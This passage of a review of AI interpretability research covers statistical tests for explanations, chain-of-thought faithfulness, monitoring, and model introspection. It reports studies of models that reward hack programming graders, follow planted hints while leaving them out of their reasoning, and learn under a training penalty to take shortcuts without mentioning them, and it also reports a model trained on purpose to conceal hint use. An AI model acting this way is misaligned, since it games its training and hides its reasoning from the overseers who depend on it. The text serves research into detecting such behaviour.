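*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability also needs statistical discipline, and that researchers should state which questions an explanation is meant to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error.

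It separates four problems that people often lump together as fragility. Estimation error means that another sample of prompts or another random seed would have given a different result. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when researchers look for a single direction but the model uses a curve. The third problem is non-identifiability, and the XOR network is an example of it. The fourth is a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, as when they treat a successful probe as proof that the model uses a concept.

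More data helps with estimation error but doesn't remove non-identifiability, which has two sources that need different remedies. With underspecification, the permitted explanations are so flexible that many of them fit the observations, as with Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps. The remedy is to permit fewer explanations, for instance only linear maps. With overdetermination, the model itself contains several sufficient pathways. Insisting on the smallest circuit then makes things worse, because in the two-copy network it forces a choice between A and B when the model uses both. The remedy is to try more interventions. This table gives the outputs when X is 0:

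| | No change | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are correct when nobody intervenes, but only the one with both parts predicts the result of every intervention. In a large network, the redundant pathways may depend on context, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate them.

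### Testing against random networks

The sanity checks on saliency maps and SAEs compared results for trained and random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test for any method that gives a score. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

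Suppose a classifier predicts sentiment from a trained model's activations with 80% accuracy. If none of 20 random copies reaches 80%, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three do, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the result gives little reason to think that training produced the pattern.

The paper tried this with 100 randomly weighted copies of BERT, an older language model. Classifiers trained on film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the real model, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from classifiers trained on the random copies. For parts of speech, only classifiers on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

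A third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The table that turns tokens into numbers explained about 45% of the variation before any layer had processed the names. Here the random copies kept the trained table and randomised only the layers, which lowered the figure to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers explained significantly more. The result supports the claim that the layers add something to the model's representation of geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

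The choice of random network determines what the test can show. Randomising the whole network tests whether training mattered, while keeping the trained token embedding table and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers contributed. Neither version can show which of several rival explanations of the same trained network is right. For example, 85 circuits that all reproduce XOR perfectly would get the same score and the same p-value.

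### When several explanations are good enough

Perhaps it doesn't matter that an explanation is not unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that explanations only need to help people predict and control a system, and they interpret part of Wu and colleagues' defence of DAS as expressing this view. They also point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

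The comparison with physics works only for explanations that agree about every relevant intervention. The A-only and B-only circuits make the same predictions when no one intervenes on the network, but different predictions when someone sets A to 1. Any claim that an explanation predicts interventions well must therefore specify which interventions, and on which prompts.

For some uses, a limited range is enough. If an edit reliably changes where a model places the Eiffel Tower and leaves its other answers alone, the person making the edit may not care which pathway it uses. A developer tracing a bug can also work with several candidate circuits, because each gives the developer something to test. The refused loan applicant may need no internal explanation, since the lender can change her debt in the application and run the model again.

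A partial explanation is much riskier when someone wants to remove a behaviour or rule it out. If a developer disables pathway A to stop a model from writing malicious code, pathway B may still produce it. A monitor that watches only A will miss cases when the model uses B. Two explanations that agree on every tested prompt may also predict different behaviour on an unfamiliar one, and an auditor deciding whether to clear a model can't just choose the more reassuring explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that the evidence allows. A developer who knows that either pathway could be responsible can disable both and check whether the behaviour has stopped.

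## Do a model's written reasons match what produced its answer?

Explaining a model with circuits or transcoders requires access to its weights and the skill to interpret the results. But anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer and get a written explanation that a loan applicant or a judge can follow, and this is the only kind of explanation most users will ever see.

### Reasons before and after the answer

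If a model answers "refuse" and someone then asks why, the reason it gives is post-hoc because it was written too late to help produce the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model reads its own earlier tokens as it writes, so each written step can affect later ones. The text may therefore be part of the computation, or it may play no part if the model could have computed the answer from the question alone. To find out, researchers change a written step and see whether the answer changes.

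Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, produced both kinds of reasoning in very small transformers. The models learned arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97, with one written step between question and answer:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The written step is 18 − 19 = −1, which wraps around to 96 modulo 97. Suppose someone changes the 18 in that step to 30. A model that works from the written step will now answer 30 − 19 = 11, while a model that works directly from the question will still answer 96. Without the change, both models write the same correct step, so a reader can't tell from it which way the model reached its answer.

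Wang and colleagues put random errors into the training data. When few of the written steps were wrong, the trained models relied on them. Above a certain error rate, the models ignored the written steps and computed the answer from the question. With error-free data, either strategy would have fitted equally well, but the models still used the written steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to learn the simpler rule, since answering from the written step takes one operation instead of two. These networks had only three layers, so the results show what training can produce, but chatbots may differ.

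In 2023, Lanham and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models, cutting it short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. When inserting a mistake doesn't change the answer, though, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected for it.

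Writing the reasons first doesn't automatically make them more faithful. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) covers eight open models that answer questions about photographs. Software removed one object from each photograph, such as a backpack, and the researchers measured how far the answer probabilities moved:

shift = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|,

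where p_k and q_k are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit. If three answers go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the shift is 0.4. Faithful explanations should mention the backpack more often when removing it causes a large shift. Explanations that the models wrote after answering followed this pattern better than step-by-step reasoning that they wrote before answering. The study used reasoning that the models wrote on request and switched off their built-in reasoning where it could, so the result may not hold for models that developers have trained to reason at length.

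### The hint test

Changing the written steps shows whether the answer depends on them. It doesn't show what they leave out, and an applicant whom a model rejected for her nationality cares most about the omission. To look for omissions, researchers plant a cue. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint towards a particular wrong answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. Since the hint apparently made the difference, a faithful account should mention it:

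faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers).

If hints switch 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those cases, the rate is 25%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They biased their prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority or by putting the correct option in the same position in every worked example. The models then chose the answer the bias favoured more often, but their written reasoning gave other reasons for the choice.

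Developers have since built reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results. Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). By Young's account, when the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training on results raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints learned to do so, but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

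Young repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. The overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size predicted little, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, but this doesn't show that models have become more honest, because Young used blunter hints and a broader criterion for acknowledging them, and the company serving R1 may have updated it.

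The rate also depends on the hint and on who does the counting. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second procedure searched for telltale words, such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The two procedures gave these rates:

| Hint | Claude as judge | Word search, then panel |
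|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports overall faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% for the same 10,276 cases under three ways of counting. The professor hint shows why they differ. Reasoning that mentions the professor's opinion and then derives the answer from chemistry passes a word search, even if the chemistry played no part in producing the answer. That mention may be enough for an auditor looking for suspicious influences, but it doesn't explain why the model chose the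 answer.

A rate below 100% may partly reflect noise. Adding almost any text to a prompt can change some answers, and a model that changes its answer for a reason unrelated to the hint will occasionally choose the hinted option. The test would count its explanation as unfaithful even though the hint had no effect.

Users may see less than the testers did. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, but the final answer shown to the user mentioned it only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, since the prompt asked the models to select one option, and a single-letter reply can't mention the hint. Whatever the cause, people who see only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

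### Comparing the reasons with the computation

Researchers can also compare a model's explanation of its answer with its internal computation. The best-known example is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The attribution graph for the same sum shows parallel paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer, but no step that corresponds to carrying.

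The graph is itself a post-hoc explanation, though interventions supported it. The mismatch could have arisen because Haiku learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, while training separately shaped its method of adding according to what produced correct answers. Because Haiku gave the sum before explaining it, the written carry could not have contributed to the answer. If Haiku had written out the column addition first, the carry might have been a real step in the calculation.

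Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, made a similar comparison for many questions that require an intermediate fact. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, for instance, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. After each answer, they asked the model for an explanation and searched its activations for the intermediate name the explanation gave. The search used a technique in which a model puts an activation into words. For Gemma-2-27B, they found the name for 69% of the explanations of correct answers and 60% of the explanations of wrong ones. For a smaller Mistral model, the figures were 51% and 33%. In one case, the model answered correctly and its explanation named the linguist Morris Halle, but the name decoded from its activations was Noam Chomsky.

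These rates could be too high or too low. The technique may miss a name that the model used, and finding a name in an activation doesn't prove that the model used it, as earlier work on probes showed. Gemma also answered only 22% of the questions correctly, so the results are weak evidence about models that do such tasks well.

An extreme case shows how convincing unfaithful reasoning can look. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to use answer hints without mentioning them while writing plausible reasoning. The model never mentioned a hint, and it scored 98% with hints and 38% without them.

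Singhal and Kumar then looked for signs of the deception inside the model, using cross-layer transcoders already available for the original Gemma. Where the transcoders reconstructed the retrained model badly, training had probably added something new. The errors were concentrated in layers 20 to 23, and two features that never activated in the original model activated in the retrained one on every prompt tested. But the transcoders couldn't distinguish reading hints from harmless changes in answer format, and the hint-specific part of the signal was about a tenth of the total change.

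They also found a correlation of 0.971 between the changes on prompts with correct hints and those on prompts with wrong hints, and took it as proof of a general concealment mechanism. The correlation doesn't prove this, because changes in format would be much the same in both conditions and would produce a high correlation anyway. The transcoders showed that training had altered the model, but an auditor would still have had to work out whether the change was sinister.

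### Do self-explanations help people predict a model?

Hint tests are designed to catch failures, so they measure little of what explanations get right. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose instead that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. They also expect hint tests to become useless as models get harder to sway, and they quote a 2025 Anthropic report saying that the company had no viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness. Hints could still sway the models in Young's data, where the five in the table above switched about 34% of answers, although some were unusually blunt.

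For the prediction test, Mayne and colleagues gave a model a short description of a real case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected its answer and explanation. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess how the first would classify another real patient whose record differed in at most two respects. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

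(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, correcting between 11.0% and 36.5% of their mistakes. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users.

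An explanation could help just by describing how any sensible model would decide. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some of this advantage may come from models seeing their own earlier reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any reasoning.

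So a model's own account does contain something specific to that model, but not much. For the Claude 4.5 models, the score was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's, so about 93% of the benefit was available from a model that had no information about Claude except its answer. In the other families, the share was between 88% and 95%. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on self-knowledge, though the other models' explanations may still have been largely true, since different models probably weigh chest pain and age in similar ways.

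Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it would not take active measures when the number of deaths was equal. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. Explanations helped least on such dilemmas, where the average score was 6.0%, and most on diabetes cases, where it was 42.8%.

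Predictions about income went wrong more often when education or occupation differed between the two cases, but not when race or sex did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that these failures mostly reflect the difficulty of putting complicated criteria into words, not an attempt to hide bias. Some error was also unavoidable, because the models don't always give the same answer twice. For one Qwen model, perfect knowledge of its usual answers would have scored 77.8%, while its explanations scored 35.6%.

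### Why the tests can disagree

The same explanations can do well on a hint test and badly on a prediction test, or the reverse. A hint test examines one influence that the testers chose because it shouldn't affect the answer, in cases where it apparently did. A prediction test averages over the ordinary differences between cases.

In an invented example, a predictor guesses 85 of a model's 100 medical decisions correctly without seeing its explanations, and 95 when it sees them. The explanations, which cite age and chest pain, fix 10 of the 15 wrong guesses, for a high score of 67%. In the other five cases, a senior doctor's note in the file changed the model's answer, and none of the explanations mentions it. A hint test on those five cases would give a score of 0%. Both scores are right, because the explanations describe the model's usual criteria well but leave out the unusual influence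 of the note.

Conversely, an explanation can pass a simple test for mentioning hints without helping an observer predict the model's next answer. One that copied out the entire prompt, for example, would mention every hint but wouldn't indicate which details mattered.

Neither test necessarily reveals the mechanism. If Haiku usually adds correctly, someone who believed its explanation about carrying would predict its answers to other sums very well. The explanation would fail only when researchers changed one of the paths inside the model. Surrogates have the same weakness. A good prediction score is a reason to use self-explanations to anticipate what a model will do in ordinary cases. Mayne and colleagues say that an average may not offer enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case, and they leave open whether their results would hold for a model with a reason to mislead. Their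 main tests covered only two-way decisions, and extending the method to free-form answers remains an open problem.

### When the task requires written steps

A model can follow a hint such as "a professor believes the answer is C" without writing out any reasoning, so it need not mention the professor. If a hint took several steps to decode, the model might have to write those steps down. Low rates of mentioning simple hints may therefore understate how much a chain of thought reveals about harder tasks. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes Google DeepMind research that found chains of thought are more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task.

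A model's written reasoning can be incomplete and still be useful for monitoring if it reveals enough. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to check the reasoning of another, OpenAI's o3-mini, for reward hacking on programming tasks. A model reward hacks when it earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective at detecting this than watching only the model's actions and outputs.

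This is the best defence of written reasoning, but it applies to fewer tasks as models improve, because stronger models can do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model could also complete many more tasks without a chain of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects this and similar statements from other developers. Google found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still described its reasoning as legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models.

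News reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, which would let it do more reasoning without writing it out, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Outsiders can't repeat most of the developers' tests, because companies often withhold the raw reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on it. Davies and Bearman want companies to give qualified third parties access to the raw reasoning and to relevant details of the model's design.

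### Penalising what the model writes

Lipton's warning about explanations tuned to please people applies more strongly to language models, because training can change the text of an explanation as easily as it changes anything else. An obvious response to a model that writes about cheating is to penalise it for writing about it. Suppose a model scores 1 point for cheating on a programming task and 0.6 on average for an honest attempt, but loses 0.7 points if its reasoning mentions a cheat. Cheating openly then scores 0.3, working honestly 0.6 and cheating without mentioning it 1, so training favours cheating without mentioning it.

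Google published a measurement of this effect in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026) used it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In a small training run that was not part of any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally extended to the reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

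In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although we can't tell from a single small run how large the effect would be elsewhere.

The two kinds of figure can be roughly combined if we assume that signs of hacking in the solutions rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would then have been 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a fall from 89 to 80, even though the total would have risen by about a quarter.

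In Google's run, the penalty reached the reasoning by mistake. Nobody was trying to make the reasoning more pleasing, as Lipton had feared. Slack and colleagues had to build a deceptive model on purpose to fool LIME, but here an error in the training set-up was enough to make the reasoning less informative. This is also worse than having an explanation that was uninformative from the start, because the reasoning at first revealed most of the shortcuts and would have been a good way to find them. Training against the shortcuts made the reasoning less useful for finding them, but the shortcuts remained.

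A model's written reasons may not match what produced its answer, even if training doesn't reward or penalize those reasons. In Anthropic's 2025 study, training rewarded results, and the models that learned to exploit hints hardly ever mentioned doing so.

Training can also make a model more likely to mention what influenced its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a modified form of reinforcement learning meant to keep reasoning faithful. The researchers used it to train a small Qwen model on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints in testing. The model followed the hints about as often as one with ordinary training, but mentioned them more often. Because no hints appeared in training, the model can't simply have learned to mention them for a reward. Rewarding such mentions directly could teach a model to cite every cue in the prompt, including those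 that had no effect on its answer.

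## Can a model report its own internal states?

When Mayne and colleagues replaced one model's explanations with another's, about nine tenths of the benefit remained. The rest might come from a model's access to its own processing, which an outside observer lacks. A model with such access could report what happened inside it instead of guessing what a sensible model would have done, and part of the critique would no longer apply to self-explanations.

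*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a self-report introspective. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. That influence must not run through text the model has already written, since anyone can read that text. Finally, the model must represent the state internally before reporting it. A chatbot that writes "I am a transformer" fails the second condition, because training taught it to write this whatever its activations contain. If someone stimulates a model so that it is likely to write "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the report is accurate and caused by the state it describes, but the model may not have represented that state before writing the word.

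Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two requirements for introspection. The model's report must draw on information that nobody could work out from the input alone (privileged access), and the model must represent its own representations, not merely use them. The claim that a model introspects therefore loses support if an outsider who sees only the input can do as well, or if the model makes the same report when the state is absent.

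### Predicting its own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to predict the first model's answers, using the same records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it used information missing from the records. When further training changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. Its advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

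As Singh and colleagues point out, the first model may simulate its answer to the hypothetical prompt and read off the property. That is a kind of privileged access, but a model can predict its behavior without being able to identify the causes. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for how similar two models' internal predictions are, which Binder and colleagues did not do, and finds no such privileged access for knowledge of language.

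Other researchers computed labels from a model's activations, showed the model labelled examples in a prompt, and asked it to label new cases. Singh and colleagues repeated two of these tests with simple classifiers that used only the initial token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. In one test, the label measured whether the model favoured a fact it had learned (the capital of France is Paris) or a false claim in the prompt (Rome). Gemma 3 27B chose the right one of three labels 48% of the time. A classifier that used only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time, so labels computed from the model's activations could often be predicted from the input alone.

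### Inserting a concept into the activations

Lindsey avoided this problem by changing the activations directly, in experiments that Anthropic first reported in 2025. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

v = a(bread) − average a(other words).

Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might have inserted a thought, asked whether it noticed one, and on some trials added the vector to the activation h at one layer, with strength α:

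h′ = h + αv.

With a thought inserted at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought and then named it correctly on about 20% of trials. With nothing inserted, none of the production models reported a thought in 100 trials, which is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The other 80% of the insertion trials failed in various ways. In one with "ocean" inserted, for instance, the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

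Two results rule out some of the more mundane explanations for Claude's reports. The same vectors didn't make Claude answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Claude also still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it discuss a concept of its choice instead of claiming a detection. But it needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, inserting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, and only two of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept.

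Several groups repeated the experiment on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) uses 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares three versions of Gemma 3 27B.

| Model | Study | Reported an insertion | Reported and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | not separated here | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
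| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat version | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with its refusal direction removed | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B before chat training | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 39.5–41.7% | not separated here | 42.3% |

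The Qwen and Llama figures are for the best layer on each measure and exclude incoherent answers. Zero false alarms in thirty trials is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10%. In the last row, Gemma without chat training reported noticing a thought about as often without an insertion as with one, which is why success rates should be read alongside false-alarm rates. Removing the direction associated with refusals greatly improved the chat version's results, probably because chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts.

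Prompting also affects detection rates. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by including a document that argued AI introspection was possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6%.

### What does the model detect?

Models notice an inserted vector much more often than they can name its concept, and their wrong guesses have little to do with that concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's study, 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Even a correct guess is ambiguous evidence that the model identified the concept, because a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question. When Lederman and Mahowald added the vector only during the prompt, and not while the model wrote its answer, correct naming fell sharply. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but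 don't reliably detect what it is.

At least one model may do better. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested six models that process images and text. Its control prompt asked for the main object in the image and the first word that came to mind, without mentioning inserted thoughts. Among the models that followed this prompt, only Gemma-3-27B named the inserted concept more often when asked about its thoughts than when given the control prompt. On 100 concepts not used to choose the settings, it reported an insertion and correctly named the concept as a thought, not as something in the image, 33% of the time.

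Detection results can also be confounded, because an insertion can push a small model towards answering yes to every question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B this push was almost identical for the detection question and for a factual question whose answer was no, with a correlation of 0.999. The effect is weaker in large models but still present. At one setting where Qwen seemed to detect insertions well, on 29% of trials it also reported feeling as though it had hands, and on 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

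As a different control, Singh and colleagues told models in the prompt that they were obsessed with a concept, but left their activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an inserted thought anyway. When the choices included a manipulated prompt, Llama did little better than chance at distinguishing that from an inserted thought, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. A general sensitivity to odd situations would explain these results. But Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models, and Lindsey had found that models could copy a sentence correctly while naming a concept inserted over its tokens. So models keep an inserted concept somewhat separate from the text, though this doesn't show that they can identify the source of an oddity.

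Work on the mechanism suggests that it is more elaborate than a bias toward saying yes. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models which of ten token positions had received an insertion, a question that such a bias doesn't help answer. They found one small group of attention heads that influenced whether the model reported a change and another that helped select the position. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that in Gemma, early features that respond to disturbances switch off later features that promote the answer "no". The mechanism could still be an anomaly detector. Singh and colleagues note that a rule could detect insertions without any real self-monitoring, by printing "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grew too large.

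An anomaly detector wouldn't help the refused loan applicant. If her nationality lowered her chances, it did so as an ordinary part of the input, through the same processing the model applies to every application, so there would be no anomaly to detect.

### What evidence would a self-explanation need?

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studies a case closer to hers. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the share of answers that matched the expert's by 64 to 68 percentage points in three small models. When asked why they had chosen that option, the models credited the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of explanations.

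Eftekharizadeh asks whether the expert's opinion influenced the computation that produced the explanation, even when the explanation doesn't mention it. Hint tests can't answer this because the text looks the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the model. Three kinds of finding there can seem to answer the question, but each needs a control that removes the cue's identity (which option the expert named) and keeps as much else as possible the same.

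| Finding | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | Those components matter for any fluent text | Random components of the same kind from the same layers |
| Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue |
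| A direction in the activations shows which option the expert named | The model encodes this but doesn't use it | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

The evidence is then the excess over the control:

specificity = Δ(intervention on the cue) − Δ(control intervention).

For edits along a direction, Δ measures how far the edit moves the probabilities of the explanation's first token. A Δ of 1 equals the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt.

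Eftekharizadeh's first two tests failed their controls. In the first test, the leading components recovered 1.85 times as much of the effect as random ones, below the threshold of 2.0 set in advance. In the second, activations copied from a run with the same cue changed the measured output by 0.194, and those from a run with a different cue changed it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on the cue.

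The directions predicted differences between cues almost perfectly, with R² between 0.94 and 0.97. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. This was larger than the effect of erasing a random direction of typical shape. But directions fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, over the 50% limit, so the result failed. It would have passed if the random direction had been the only comparison. The effect was negligible in Qwen3-8B and undetectable in Qwen3-1.7B.

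A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did meet the criterion on one of the two interventions. But an audit showed that edits along the cue direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one. This difference in size could explain the larger effect. Eftekharizadeh rightly reports both the pass and the problem without changing the criterion.

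The explanations may still have used the cue, because the edits covered a single direction at a single position and the sentence about the expert was still in the prompt, where later tokens could attend to it. The design also can't separate which option the expert named from whether the expert agreed with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh concludes that causal access is "not established". That conclusion covers four small models, but the controls would be useful for testing any claim that a model's explanation draws on the real cause of its answer.

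### Training a model to describe activations

Since models report their own states so unreliably, some researchers train a separate copy to do it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. They add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, rescaled to the same length:

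h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The oracle learns from about a million examples, whose tasks include yes-or-no classification, answering questions about hidden instructions, and predicting the text before or after an activation.

An oracle might do well by reconstructing the original text and answering from that, in which case an auditor could just read the text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested oracles on facts that did not appear in the text. They trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, gave them only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food or sport. Oracles for open models got about 14% right, compared with 5% without the oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. In another test, the oracle had to find a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never state. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with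 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

The oracles evidently extract some information from the activations, but most of their answers on these tests were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses when its confidence is low, because it isn't trained to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes using better conversational data and activations from several layers at once, but still lists reconstruction of the text as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

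An oracle's answer is a post-hoc explanation even when the oracle began as a copy of the model it describes. The original model was not trained to support the method, and investigators have a second large network to debug. The oracle also describes what an activation contains, which may differ from what the model uses.

### Descriptions that only have to reconstruct

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted a method that didn't depend on questions with known answers. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a paragraph of English z, and a reconstructor turns the paragraph back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

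‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

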